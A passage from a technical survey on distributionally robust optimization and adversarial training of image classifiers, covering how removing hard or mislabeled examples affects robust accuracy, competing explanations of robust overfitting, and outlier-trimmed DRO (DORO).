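Hu and colleagues did not edit any data, but the higher error rates of unrestricted DRO in their comparisons are consistent with the results of experiments that did. On several datasets, DRO's error also varied more than ERM's between random splits. The standard deviation was 5.0 points for DRO and 0.7 for ERM on Blood, and 5.4 and 0.4 on the Letter subcategories. On Adult and MNIST, the two methods' error rates varied equally little.

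These were linear models with a convex objective, so the optimizer probably isn't the cause here either. The DRO models had stopped making confident predictions on two datasets, Blood and Fourclass, and on Fourclass too DRO's error varied more than ERM's (2.6 points against 1.4). If a model's predictions are close to one half, a slightly different training sample can reverse many of them. Over-pessimism therefore explains the results on these two datasets at least as well as outliers do.

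The first author of the COMPAS study later gave another reason why DRO can disappoint, one that involves neither outliers nor over-pessimism. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, considers a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained with squared error and gradient descent. Each step changes the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = -a \sum_i q_i \,(\theta_t^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_i,$$

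where $a$ is the step size and $q_i$ is the current weight of example $i$. Every step is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one of the solutions that such steps can reach fits all the labels, and it doesn't depend on the weights. Zhai proves that training converges to this solution if the step size is small enough and each weight settles at a positive value. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO then all produce the same model.

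Zhai illustrated this with six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. The three methods converged to the same parameters when there was no penalty on large parameters or only a small penalty. They converged to different parameters only when the penalty was so large that the training loss could not reach zero.

In this setting, removing an example changes the final solution, because it takes one input out of the sum and leaves one label fewer to fit, but lowering the example's weight does not. A mislabeled example therefore does the same damage under ERM as under DRO. The COMPAS networks must have been in a different situation, at least during the epochs shown, since flipped labels hurt DRO much more than ERM. CVaR also doesn't meet the theorem's condition whenever it gives some examples zero weight.

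Zhai also cites a large empirical study that found reweighting did no better than ERM on most real datasets and attributed earlier reports of an advantage to poorly tuned ERM baselines. Outliers are thus one of several possible reasons for a disappointing DRO result, and these reasons are hard to distinguish without editing the data.

### Hard images in adversarial training

Lee and colleagues tested how removing training examples affects adversarial training, using the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained a large network for 90 epochs with a perturbation radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and ranked the images by how often the network had misclassified them. They then removed some images and continued training to epoch 110. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), a stronger test than ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD).

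| Training set | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, A³ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |

Removing the hardest fifth of the images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered standard accuracy, measured on unperturbed photographs, by 2.5 points. Removing the easiest fifth barely affected standard accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points.

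Robust accuracy stopped improving and began to decline once Lee and colleagues removed more than about 20% of the images, though the turning point depended on the radius. They consider finding the best cutoff intractable.

In a further test, Lee and colleagues trained a network on the 10,000 hardest images and 10,000 random ones until the scheduled drop in the learning rate. They then continued training from that point in three separate runs, using all the images, only the hard ones, or only the random ones. Test robust accuracy fell in the two runs that kept the hard images and rose in the run that dropped them. Because the runs had the same starting point, the difference must come from the data used after it.

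In a smaller set of 5,000 hard and 5,000 random images, dropping the hard ones midway through training improved test accuracy under both standard and adversarial training, but adversarial training gained more. Hard images made up a far larger share of this set than of CIFAR-10 as a whole.

### The radius determines which images are useful

Lee and colleagues also removed the hardest 10% of images in experiments with other datasets and smaller radii. The table gives accuracies in percent before and after removal. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in a hundred classes, SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and STL-10 is a small dataset of larger images.

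| Dataset and radius | Standard | Robust, PGD | Robust, A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 8 | 87.19 → 86.44 | 56.44 → 56.18 | 51.80 → 52.56 |
| CIFAR-10, radius 4 | 91.78 → 91.24 | 72.60 → 73.03 | 71.96 → 72.64 |
| CIFAR-10, radius 2 | 94.17 → 92.95 | 83.20 → 82.73 | 83.04 → 82.70 |
| CIFAR-100, radius 8 | 62.88 → 62.28 | 31.82 → 31.64 | 27.36 → 28.05 |
| SVHN, radius 8 | 92.96 → 92.68 | 52.88 → 55.52 | 35.20 → 40.87 |
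| STL-10, radius 8 | 66.95 → 66.75 | 36.49 → 35.27 | 33.12 → 33.15 |

Robust accuracy under A³ rose in five of the six cases, but by less than one percentage point except on SVHN. Lee and colleagues do not report run-to-run variation for these figures, so the smallest changes may be noise. Standard accuracy fell in every case. At radius 2, removal lowered all three measures.

Robust accuracy depends on the radius in the same way when adversarial training uses only the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images. It was 8.68% at radius 8, 9.04% at radius 4 and 22.54% at radius 2, compared with 10% for guessing. Training on the 10,000 easiest images gave 51.51% at radius 4 and 62.00% at radius 2.

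The hard images therefore contain information that a network can use under a small enough attack. Changing every pixel by 8 may leave a crane easy to recognize in a clear photograph but make a crane in fog look like a heron. If so, a radius of 8 is reasonable for the clear photograph and over-pessimistic for the foggy one. An engineer could then shrink the radius for the foggy photograph instead of removing it from the training set.

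### Random removal as a control

Removing images also shrinks the training set, which alone tends to reduce robust accuracy. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) separated the effect of size from that of quality by also removing equal numbers of images at random. They measured an image's quality by its learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network classifies it correctly under attack, and averaged the ranking of images over ten runs.

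They then retrained from scratch on smaller and smaller sets and recorded the best robust accuracy during each run. They measured it with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is more reliable than PGD alone. Random removal quickly lowered this accuracy. When they removed the least stable images first, they could discard up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and lose less than one point. Removing only the least stable images sometimes gave better results than training on the full set.

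Zhai and colleagues had no random-removal control on COMPAS. It matters less there, because a smaller training set would hardly make DRO more stable.

The benefit also depended on the size of the network. At a radius of 12, Dong and colleagues found that removing the least stable 20% of CIFAR-10 helped small networks the most. The gain shrank with depth, and removal harmed a large 34-layer network. Lee and colleagues still found a gain with a 28-layer network of the same type and width, but they used a smaller radius and a different attack, and they removed examples later. A larger network may learn something from hard images that a smaller one cannot.

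The least stable images are mostly not labeling errors. Dong and colleagues found many of them ambiguous or poorly matched to their labels, but concluded that such data "is not simply label noise". They also cite research that found few label errors in benchmark datasets, so removing 20% or 40% of the images must discard mainly correctly labeled ones. With standard training, the less stable half of CIFAR-10 even produced a more accurate model than the more stable half. Dong and colleagues present removal as a way to study the data and advise against using it as a training method, because it lowers standard accuracy.

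The ambiguous images also account for much of the standard accuracy lost in adversarial training. As Dong and colleagues removed more of them, the gap in standard accuracy between standard and adversarial training narrowed. When trained on only the most stable 10% of the images, the two methods reached similar standard accuracy on all three datasets, with adversarial training slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Removing images at random left the gap unchanged or widened it. This is further evidence that a radius acceptable for clear images can be over-pessimistic for ambiguous ones.

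Robust overfitting, the fall in test robust accuracy late in adversarial training, disappeared on CIFAR-10 once Dong and colleagues had removed about 30% of the images, again starting with the least stable. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions for perturbed and unperturbed images, it disappeared once they had removed about 50%. Robust overfitting often remained prominent when they removed images at random.

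The main results in both studies are averages over the whole test set. If removal made the network less robust on a rare group, such as crane chicks, the average would hardly change. Zhai and colleagues reported results for the worst group on COMPAS, but their four groups were broad and had nearly equal accuracy. None of these experiments shows how removing high-loss examples affects the small groups that worst-case training is often used to protect.

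### The attack used for scoring can reverse the result

In the 10% removal test on CIFAR-10 at radius 8, robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points under A³ and fell by 0.3 under PGD. Dong and colleagues also found, in five repeated runs, that the effect of removing examples depended on the attack. Training on all of CIFAR-10 gave about two points more robust accuracy under PGD, even with 1,000 attack steps, than training without the least stable 20% of examples. There was no clear difference under two attacks that do not use gradients. The smaller set may even have been better under AutoAttack and under an attack built on a separate network.

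Dong and colleagues suspect that ambiguous images distort the loss around them. These images lie near the decision boundary, so the permitted regions around images of different classes may overlap. A network trained to fit them all could have a loss surface on which gradient steps fail to find the most damaging perturbation. PGD would then overstate the network's robustness, and a researcher who used only PGD would conclude that hard images help.

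Some training methods do the opposite of removal and give selected examples more influence. MART, for example, builds on an approach like TRADES and puts a larger penalty on images whose correct label has a low predicted probability. GAIRAT weights each image according to its estimated distance from the decision boundary. Dong and colleagues argue that both methods emphasize low-quality images. They compared each one with a simpler baseline on CIFAR-10:

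| Method | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.07 | 48.12 |
| GAIRAT | 59.51 | 32.34 |
| TRADES | 52.56 | 48.58 |
| MART | 53.81 | 46.57 |

GAIRAT appeared 7.4 points better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but was 15.8 points worse under AutoAttack. MART appeared 1.3 points better than TRADES under PGD but was 2.0 points worse under AutoAttack. MART differs from TRADES in more than its emphasis on hard images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that emphasis. The results still show that adding weight to individual examples can be harmful in adversarial training too, and that a weak attack can hide the harm.

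### Random labels on the hardest images

Wrong labels do not seem to be the main reason why hard images reduce robustness, because adding many more of them barely changed robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues randomized the labels of the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, which should have made about 4,500 labels wrong, or 9% of the training set. Removing the same images instead raised robust accuracy from 46.07% to 48.81% under A³. The pattern was similar with TRADES, where robust accuracy was 46.69% with the original labels, 46.15% with random labels and 48.78% after removal.

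Including these images therefore lowered robust accuracy by two to three points, while giving them correct rather than random labels raised it by about half a point. This fits poorly with the idea that hard images are harmful because they are mislabeled. Apparently an ambiguous image with the right label can reduce robustness almost as much as one with a random label. Randomizing the labels did lower standard accuracy, so the correct labels helped the network recognize unperturbed images.

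Label errors can harm adversarial training, since randomizing the labels of the 5,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy. Paleka and Sanyal's argument about the location of errors may explain this, because a typical image has many more neighbors that an error can expose to attack than an unusual image does.

The gain from removal also depends on when it is measured. In the label experiment, removing 5,000 images raised accuracy at the end of training by 2.7 points. In the earlier test with 110 epochs, removing the hardest 5,000 at epoch 90 raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, from a higher starting level of 51.8%. The two experiments also differ in when the removal took place, but the comparison suggests that much of the harm from hard images occurs late in training and that stopping earlier might avoid it.

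In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared adversarial and standard training on data with wrong labels. They found that label noise can reduce accuracy on unperturbed images less under adversarial training than under standard training. This agrees with the MNIST experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, in which adversarially trained models did not fit some of the wrong labels.

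Label noise affects reweighting DRO and adversarial training differently. On COMPAS, flipped labels hurt reweighting DRO much more than ERM. Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training can tolerate flipped labels better than ordinary training, but they measured this tolerance by standard accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues found that fitting wrong labels can make a network much easier to attack while barely changing its standard accuracy.

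## Training curves: robust overfitting and its rival explanations

The removal experiments suggest that hard images do much of their harm late in adversarial training. Robust overfitting begins at the same stage, while robust accuracy on the training set is still rising. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for it. In some, the cause is outliers or something close to them, but one implies that adversarial training is not pessimistic enough.

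### The finding of 2020 and its standing today

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a Wide ResNet, a large image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They attacked every training image with ten steps of PGD at a radius of 8. At epochs 100 and 150 they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by a factor of ten. The network's robust error (the share of attacked test images that it misclassified) rose from 43.2% shortly after the first cut to 51.4% by the end of training.

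The same pattern appeared on other datasets. The table gives accuracies in percent at the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy and at the end of training.

| Dataset and radius | Robust, best | Robust, final | Standard, best checkpoint | Standard, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
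| ImageNet, 4 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

On the three smaller datasets, standard accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so checking only unperturbed images would not have revealed the problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) followed individual test images from the best checkpoint to the last and found that the images that lost robustness were still classified correctly without an attack. The ImageNet figures are less certain because, when Rice and colleagues continued training a published model, the standard deviation of its robust accuracy over the last five epochs was almost nine points.

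Cutting the learning rate improves robust accuracy at first, but accuracy then falls as training continues. With a smaller network, a ResNet-18, the best robust accuracy was 50.7% after a cut from 0.1 to 0.05 and 54.0% after a cut to 0.006. Schedules that lowered the rate gradually produced smoother curves, but the networks still overfitted and their peak accuracy was lower. Overfitting can also occur without a cut, and it seems to depend more on the rate being low than on lowering it. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, robust accuracy began to fall before the first cut. The ImageNet model in the table deteriorated at a constant rate of 0.001.

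Early stopping works well. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and chose the ResNet-18 checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on them. It scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint by test accuracy. They also tried penalties on large parameters and two ways of altering the training images, but models trained to the end with these methods reached at most 51.2%.

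The result also changed how researchers read earlier progress. The 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES, which had seemed a large improvement over ordinary adversarial training, came from an early checkpoint. With the same kind of network and attack, ordinary adversarial training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint.

Six years later, engineers can avoid most of the fall by stopping early or softening the labels, but its cause is still disputed. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, list it among the open problems of adversarial training. *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls the wider gap between training and test robustness "a persistent challenge". According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), researchers still study robust overfitting separately from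 other kinds of overfitting. One of these is catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse that occurs when training uses a one-step attack. Rice and colleagues distinguish the two because a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, while robust overfitting shows up only on new images.

### Memorized labels on hard examples

Adversarial training normally uses one-hot labels, which give probability 1 to one class and 0 to all others. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that such labels are wrong for some perturbed images. For the crane in fog, a sensible prediction after an attack might be 60% crane and 40% heron, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.51. Training can still lower that loss by pushing the prediction toward 100% crane, and late in training the network is flexible enough to do this one image at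 a time. The resulting decision boundary fits the training images but makes new images easier to attack.

They stress that their explanation can apply even when all the dataset's labels are correct, whereas the argument of Sanyal and colleagues needs mislabeled training examples. The one-hot label on the crane in fog affects training somewhat as an outlier would, even though the crane is not an outlier.

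Dong, Xu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting did not occur at small radii, where even an attacked image keeps a clear class. Second, when they trained two networks from different random starting points, the networks largely agreed on which training images had high loss under attack. The rank correlation was 0.85, meaning they put more than 90% of pairs of images in the same order. The result was similar for two different network designs, so hardness is mostly a property of the data. The explanation requires this agreement, but the agreement is only weak evidence for it, since the same images could be hard for every network without causing the fall in robust accuracy.

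Their experiments with random labels show that networks can memorize on the required scale. TRADES fitted nearly all of CIFAR-10 under attack even when every label was random. Ordinary adversarial training failed to do so, apparently because its gradients change too abruptly from one update to the next, but it succeeded once they added the loss on unperturbed images early in training.

Filtering the training examples comes closer to a causal test. In co-teaching, two networks train together, and each selects the examples the other learns from to keep out those with suspect labels. With this filter, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.1 points from the best checkpoint to the last, compared with 5.9 points without it. The filter is no better than other loss-based rules at distinguishing mislabeled examples from correctly labeled ones that are hard to classify, so the result supports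 a link between robust overfitting and hard examples in general.

In Lee and colleagues' adversarially trained network, test robust accuracy began to fall at epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped and training robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images did not change. Both the fall and the rise were larger at larger radii. In standard training, test accuracy declined only marginally after the same learning-rate drop. A lower learning rate changes many things at once, so the timing alone could be a coincidence. Lee and colleagues also ran training with and without the hard images from a shared starting point, and the results make a coincidence less likely.

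### Labels that no longer match perturbed images

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), Dong, Liu and Shang, who also ran the removal experiments based on learning stability, extend the idea from hard images to all images. They start from an input's true label distribution, which is the probability of each class given that exact input. An attack lowers the probability of the correct class, but training keeps the original label. If a perturbed image of a crane has a 90% chance of being a crane and a 10% chance of being a heron, and every such image keeps the label "crane", they count 10% label noise.

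They derive a lower bound on this noise. Let $\bar p$ be the average true probability of the given label before the attack, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of that probability as the image changes. Let $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ be its smallest and largest curvature within the radius $r$. For an attack that takes one step against the true probabilities, the share of noisy labels among $n$ examples is, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, at least

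$$\frac{r}{2}\,(1-\bar p)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{r^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\gamma}}.$$

In the proof, the attack moves the true label distribution by at least the amount in the first two terms. The assigned labels don't change, so the two distributions now differ by that amount. The share of wrong labels is at least as large as this difference, apart from the sampling error in the last term.

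For small $r$, the bound grows with the radius and shrinks as the images become clearer. Dong, Liu and Shang use this to explain why robust overfitting disappears at small radii and on high-quality data. But the bound's first two terms cancel at $r = 2(1-\bar p)\,\sigma_m/(L\sigma_M)$, and beyond that radius it is uninformative. The bound also requires the probability to curve upward in every direction around each image, which fails wherever the probability is at a peak, as it might be for an especially clear photograph.

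In the example, "crane" is still the most probable label for every perturbed crane, so this kind of "noise" leaves no image with a label as wrong as the egret's. Randomly relabeling 10% of the cranes as herons would have a different effect. People barely notice a change of 8 per pixel, so the true probabilities can shift only if they depend on details of the image that people don't use.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Dong, Liu and Shang perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then ran standard training on this fixed set. The network overfitted prominently at a perturbation radius of 16, but it did not overfit on the original images, or on images with random pixel noise even at a radius of 80. Perturbation therefore causes this overfitting only when it points toward another class.

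They also tested whether adversarial training shows epoch-wise double descent, as it should if it contains hidden label noise. Standard training on noisy labels can produce this pattern, in which the test error falls, rises, and falls again if training continues long enough. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at a fixed learning rate for far longer than usual. The robust error fell again after about 1,000 epochs in a relatively large network, fell and then rose in a medium-sized one, and only fell in a small one. Researchers had seen the same dependence on size in standard training with noisy labels.

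This qualifies a conclusion of Rice and colleagues, who treated double descent and robust overfitting as separate phenomena. In their experiments, widening the network eventually raised robust accuracy, but networks of every width still lost accuracy late in training. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, too few to see a second descent.

### Examples with small losses

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that examples with small losses cause the fall. They noticed that training against a weak attack, which does not lead to robust overfitting, leaves mostly small losses, while training against a strong attack leaves a mixture of small and large ones. They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8 and left out examples whose losses fell in chosen ranges.

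Removing small-loss examples from the start prevented the decline, but removing large-loss examples at epoch 100, before the decline began, did not. Yu and colleagues then divided the small-loss examples into those whose losses were already small before the learning-rate cut and those whose losses became small after it, and found that the second group was mainly responsible for the decline. They interpret this to mean that as the network becomes more robust, some attacks stop being a challenge, and fitting these easy perturbed images damages robustness.

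To keep all the data in use, they set a minimum loss of 1.5 and raised the loss of any example below it. One version multiplies the loss by a factor, and the other slightly changes the network's weights to make small-loss examples harder. The table gives test robust accuracy in percent at the best and final checkpoints.

| Method | PGD, best | PGD, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
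| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| Scaled losses | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| Perturbed weights | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Perturbing the weights nearly eliminates the decline and raises the best AutoAttack result by almost three points. Scaling the losses also nearly eliminates the decline, but it leaves the network much more vulnerable to attack, so a flat curve doesn't prove that a method is good. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that after the first learning-rate cut, the share of training images with a loss below 0.5 grew to more than 40% under ordinary adversarial training. With perturbed weights, the share was only 20% at epoch 200.

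The conflict with the memorization account is smaller than it seems, because Lee and colleagues rank images by history and Yu and colleagues rank them by current loss, so both may be describing the same images. A loss of 1.5 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of only 22%, so "small-loss" images include many that the network still gets wrong. The images that do most of the harm also had larger losses until the learning rate dropped. For example, an image of a crane in fog that the network memorizes at epoch 110 is hard by its history but has a small loss from then on.

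The results on removing large-loss images are harder to reconcile. Lee and colleagues stopped the decline by dropping hard images at the learning-rate cut, but Yu and colleagues removed large-loss images at about the same point and still saw the decline. The loss at a single epoch is a noisier measure of difficulty than a record of many epochs. The amount removed also matters, since Dong, Liu and Shang had to discard about 30% of CIFAR-10 before robust overfitting disappeared. No one has shown that either difference explains the conflict.

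Removing small-loss examples is also an indirect test, because it would probably help under several of the explanations. An example leaves the training batch as soon as its loss falls below the limit, so the network can't fit any example closely, whether easy, hard or mislabeled. This works much like early stopping applied to each image separately.

### A trainer that overpowers the attacker

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, object that memorized labels don't explain why adversarial training overfits when standard training hardly does. They focus on the attacker, which standard training lacks, and treat adversarial training as a game between the attacker and the network. At a high learning rate the two are in balance, and the network can fit only part of what the attacker produces. A lower rate lets the network draw a more intricate boundary around each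 training image, and the attacker, whose settings haven't changed, is then too weak to maintain the balance.

Their account of the damage relies on non-robust features, the informative patterns that an attack can reverse. Suppose the attacker adds heron-like patterns to a training photograph of a crane:

1. Before the learning-rate cut, the network calls the perturbed photograph a heron.
2. After the cut, it fits the label "crane", and in doing so it learns to associate those heron-like patterns with cranes.
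3. At test time, an attacker who wants a real heron misclassified as a crane can add more heron-like patterns. These are easier to find from a heron photograph than patterns of another class.

Several checks on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues saved perturbed training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Accuracy on these images stayed below 25% without a learning-rate cut, but the network classified most of them correctly after a cut. Robust accuracy did not decline during a full run without a cut. It declined soon after the cut whenever they made one, and larger cuts caused larger declines.

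A more specific check concerns pairs of classes. If the network often mistook attacked training images of cranes for herons before the cut, it should mistake attacked test images of herons for cranes more often after it. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between these two kinds of error rose steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one.

They also found that robust overfitting peaked at a radius of about 10 and weakened at larger radii. They explain that a weak attack gives the network few false patterns to memorize, while a very strong attack can still counter the network.

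The learning-rate cut can't be the whole cause, since SVHN and ImageNet networks declined without one. The account still holds if a low learning rate is enough, because both of those networks had one. A more serious difficulty is that standard training on the fixed set of perturbed images also overfitted, although no attacker was active during training. Wang and colleagues could answer that the fixed images already contain patterns from other classes for the network to memorize. But then the harm comes from the mismatch between those patterns and the labels, and the account becomes similar to that of Dong, Liu and Shang.

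### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues propose that late in training, a network discards useful information from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. Suppose wheels add 2 to the network's scores for both "automobile" and "truck". The odds of automobile against truck don't change, but the odds of automobile against frog rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Shared features therefore help early in training, when the network still confuses automobiles with frogs. Once it can tell them apart, most of the remaining loss on an automobile comes from the probability assigned to "truck". With a one-hot label, the network can lower that loss by relying less on wheels and more on something exclusive to automobiles, such as the shape of the roof, which leaves an attacker fewer features to overcome.

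To measure this, Wei and colleagues multiply each feature in the network's last layer by its weight for a class and average the result over attacked test images of that class. They then add up the positive cosine similarities between the averages of different classes. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, the sum rose until epoch 108, when test robust accuracy peaked, and had dropped considerably by the end of training. Heat maps of selected images were consistent with this result. For one image of a car, the best checkpoint used the whole car, including a wheel, and the last used only the roof.

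This explanation does not depend on outliers, because the one-hot label "automobile" is correct and the photograph can be clear. As in the memorization account, the harm comes from the pressure to reach 100% confidence. When Wei and colleagues used softer labels from a second network, the shared features remained and robust accuracy declined much less.

The evidence is still correlational. Softer labels change the network's confidence as well as its features, so experiments with them can't show that losing shared features causes the decline. Memorizing individual images could also make the classes' features less alike, in which case the loss of shared features would be a symptom of memorization.

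### Sampling error and a more pessimistic objective

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, trace robust overfitting to the finite size of the training set. Let $\phi_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $i$ after the worst perturbation within the radius. For a fixed $\theta$, the average of these losses is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new attacked examples. But training chooses $\theta$ after seeing the sample, and so it favors parameters that happen to do well on that sample:

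$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i(\theta)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\theta\, \mathbb E\big[\phi(\theta)\big].$$

The perturbations do not protect against this error. They cover every image within $r$ of a training image, but a new photograph of a crane differs from all the training photographs by much more than 8 per pixel.

The same inequality holds for ERM, so it can't by itself explain why adversarial training overfits more. The linear classifier under attack suggests one reason. The attack widened the gap between the losses of the easy example and the one near the boundary from 0.45 to 0.92. When losses vary more between examples, their average varies more between samples, so there is more chance variation for training to fit.

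Bennouna and colleagues respond by giving the adversary another power. It first perturbs each input and then also changes the distribution within a KL ball. Leaving aside the part of their method that deals with corrupted training data, and letting the adversary reweight only existing examples, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_i q_i\,\phi_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac1n\sum_i \log\frac{1}{n q_i} \le \rho, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

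The KL divergence has the same order of arguments as in the confidence set of Chan and colleagues, who include Van Parys and Bennouna. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives weights proportional to $1/(\eta - \phi_i)$ for some $\eta$ above the highest loss, so examples with higher losses get more weight.

Suppose the ten losses from the derivations are losses under attack. At a radius of $\rho = 0.16$, $\eta$ is about 5. The mislabeled example's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.34, and the rare example's weight falls to 0.086. These shifts are milder than most in the earlier table but go in the same direction. If robust overfitting came mainly from mislabeled or ambiguous images, we would expect this objective to make it worse. But Bennouna and colleagues report that the objective improves robust accuracy.

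An older result from Rice and colleagues also favors sampling error. They added 500,000 images that a standard classifier had labeled automatically. Some of those labels must have been wrong, yet severe robust overfitting disappeared. The best checkpoint reached a robust accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 53.3% without the extra images, although accuracy fluctuated widely at the end of training. If wrong labels were the whole problem, adding these images should not have helped so much. But a larger training set is also harder to memorize, so the result does not rule out memorization.

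### Observations that would separate the accounts

Much of the existing evidence fits several explanations. Robust overfitting is weak or absent at small radii, and every explanation can account for this. Softer labels reduce robust overfitting, but they correct mismatched labels, discourage memorization and preserve shared features, and any of these effects could be the reason.

The most informative test would use an artificial dataset whose true label probabilities are known. Its classes would lie more than $2r$ apart, so that no permitted perturbation could make an image's label wrong or doubtful, and training would continue until the training robust loss was close to zero. If test robust accuracy still declined late in training, neither mismatched labels nor doubtful one-hot labels could be the cause on this dataset. If it declined only after the classes were moved closer together, with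 the sample size and learning rates unchanged, the label-based explanations would gain strong support.

In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that large networks can reach an arbitrarily small adversarial training error and still resist attacks on new data if the data are of good quality, the classes are well separated and the perturbations are not too large. They prove this by constructing such networks, so the result does not show whether training would find them.

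If the decline did occur on separated classes, varying the number of examples would test for sampling error, whose effect should shrink as the sample grows. Varying the learning rate would test the game account. Two networks can reach the same training robust accuracy, one with a long run at a high rate and the other with a short run at a low rate. If Wang and colleagues are right, only the network trained at the low rate should overfit much. The 1,000-epoch experiment suggests that a constant rate can also lead to overfitting, but it did not compare high and low rates at equal training accuracy.

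An experimenter could tell small-loss examples from memorized hard ones by recording each image's history up to the learning-rate cut and identifying the images whose losses become small after it. One training run would drop the small-loss images that had been hard before the cut, and another would drop an equal number that had been easy. If only the first run prevented the decline, the small-loss explanation would reduce to the memorization explanation.

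A direct comparison could also show whether the remedy is more pessimism or less. Two runs would start from the same adversarially trained network and use a training set with known label errors. One would add the KL term, and the other would drop the examples with the highest losses under attack, as many as there are label errors. Both would need to be evaluated with AutoAttack, because PGD can make extra weight on selected images look beneficial, as it did for GAIRAT. If the KL term gave higher final robust accuracy despite putting more weight on wrong labels, outliers would be unlikely to be the main cause of the decline.

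## Trimming the highest losses in reweighted training

In reweighting DRO, a learner can drop the highest losses and still prepare for the worst case. Zhai and colleagues do both in distributionally and outlier robust optimization (DORO), which they introduced alongside their COMPAS experiments. DORO first removes the data most likely to be contamination, and then the usual adversary reweights the rest. This follows the order of events that Blanchet and colleagues describe.

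### A best-case removal inside a worst-case objective

DORO starts from Huber's model, in which the training distribution $P_{\text{train}}$ mixes the clean distribution $P$ with a share of outliers. The user doesn't know that share and sets $\varepsilon$ as an estimate of it. Where the estimate and the truth differ, $\varepsilon_0$ stands for the true share. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \inf_{P'} \Big\{ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal U_\rho(P')} \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \;:\; P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon \tilde P' \text{ for some } \tilde P' \Big\}.$$

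Each $P'$ is a candidate for the clean distribution, obtained by removing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data. The adversary finds the worst reweighting of each candidate, and the infimum is the lowest worst-case loss among the candidates.

Zhai and colleagues prove that for the Cressie-Read family, which includes CVaR and chi-squared, the best way to remove a fraction of a dataset is always to remove the examples with the highest losses. In the dual form, the adversary's value depends on the average of a power of $(\ell - \eta)_+$, and this power never falls as the loss $\ell$ rises. Removing the highest losses therefore lowers the average the most, whatever the threshold $\eta$. This means the computation can be done in two steps, first trimming the highest losses and then running ordinary DRO on the remaining examples.

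If $\varepsilon$ is at least the real noise level $\varepsilon_0$, the true $P$ is among the candidates, because the removed part may contain clean data as well as outliers. This is why Zhai and colleagues advise against setting $\varepsilon$ below $\varepsilon_0$.

### The ten examples after trimming

The ten losses in the derivations were 0.2 for each of eight easy examples, 1.0 for a valid rare example and 4.0 for a mislabeled one. At $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR gave the rare and mislabeled examples a weight of 0.50 each, so the objective was 2.5.

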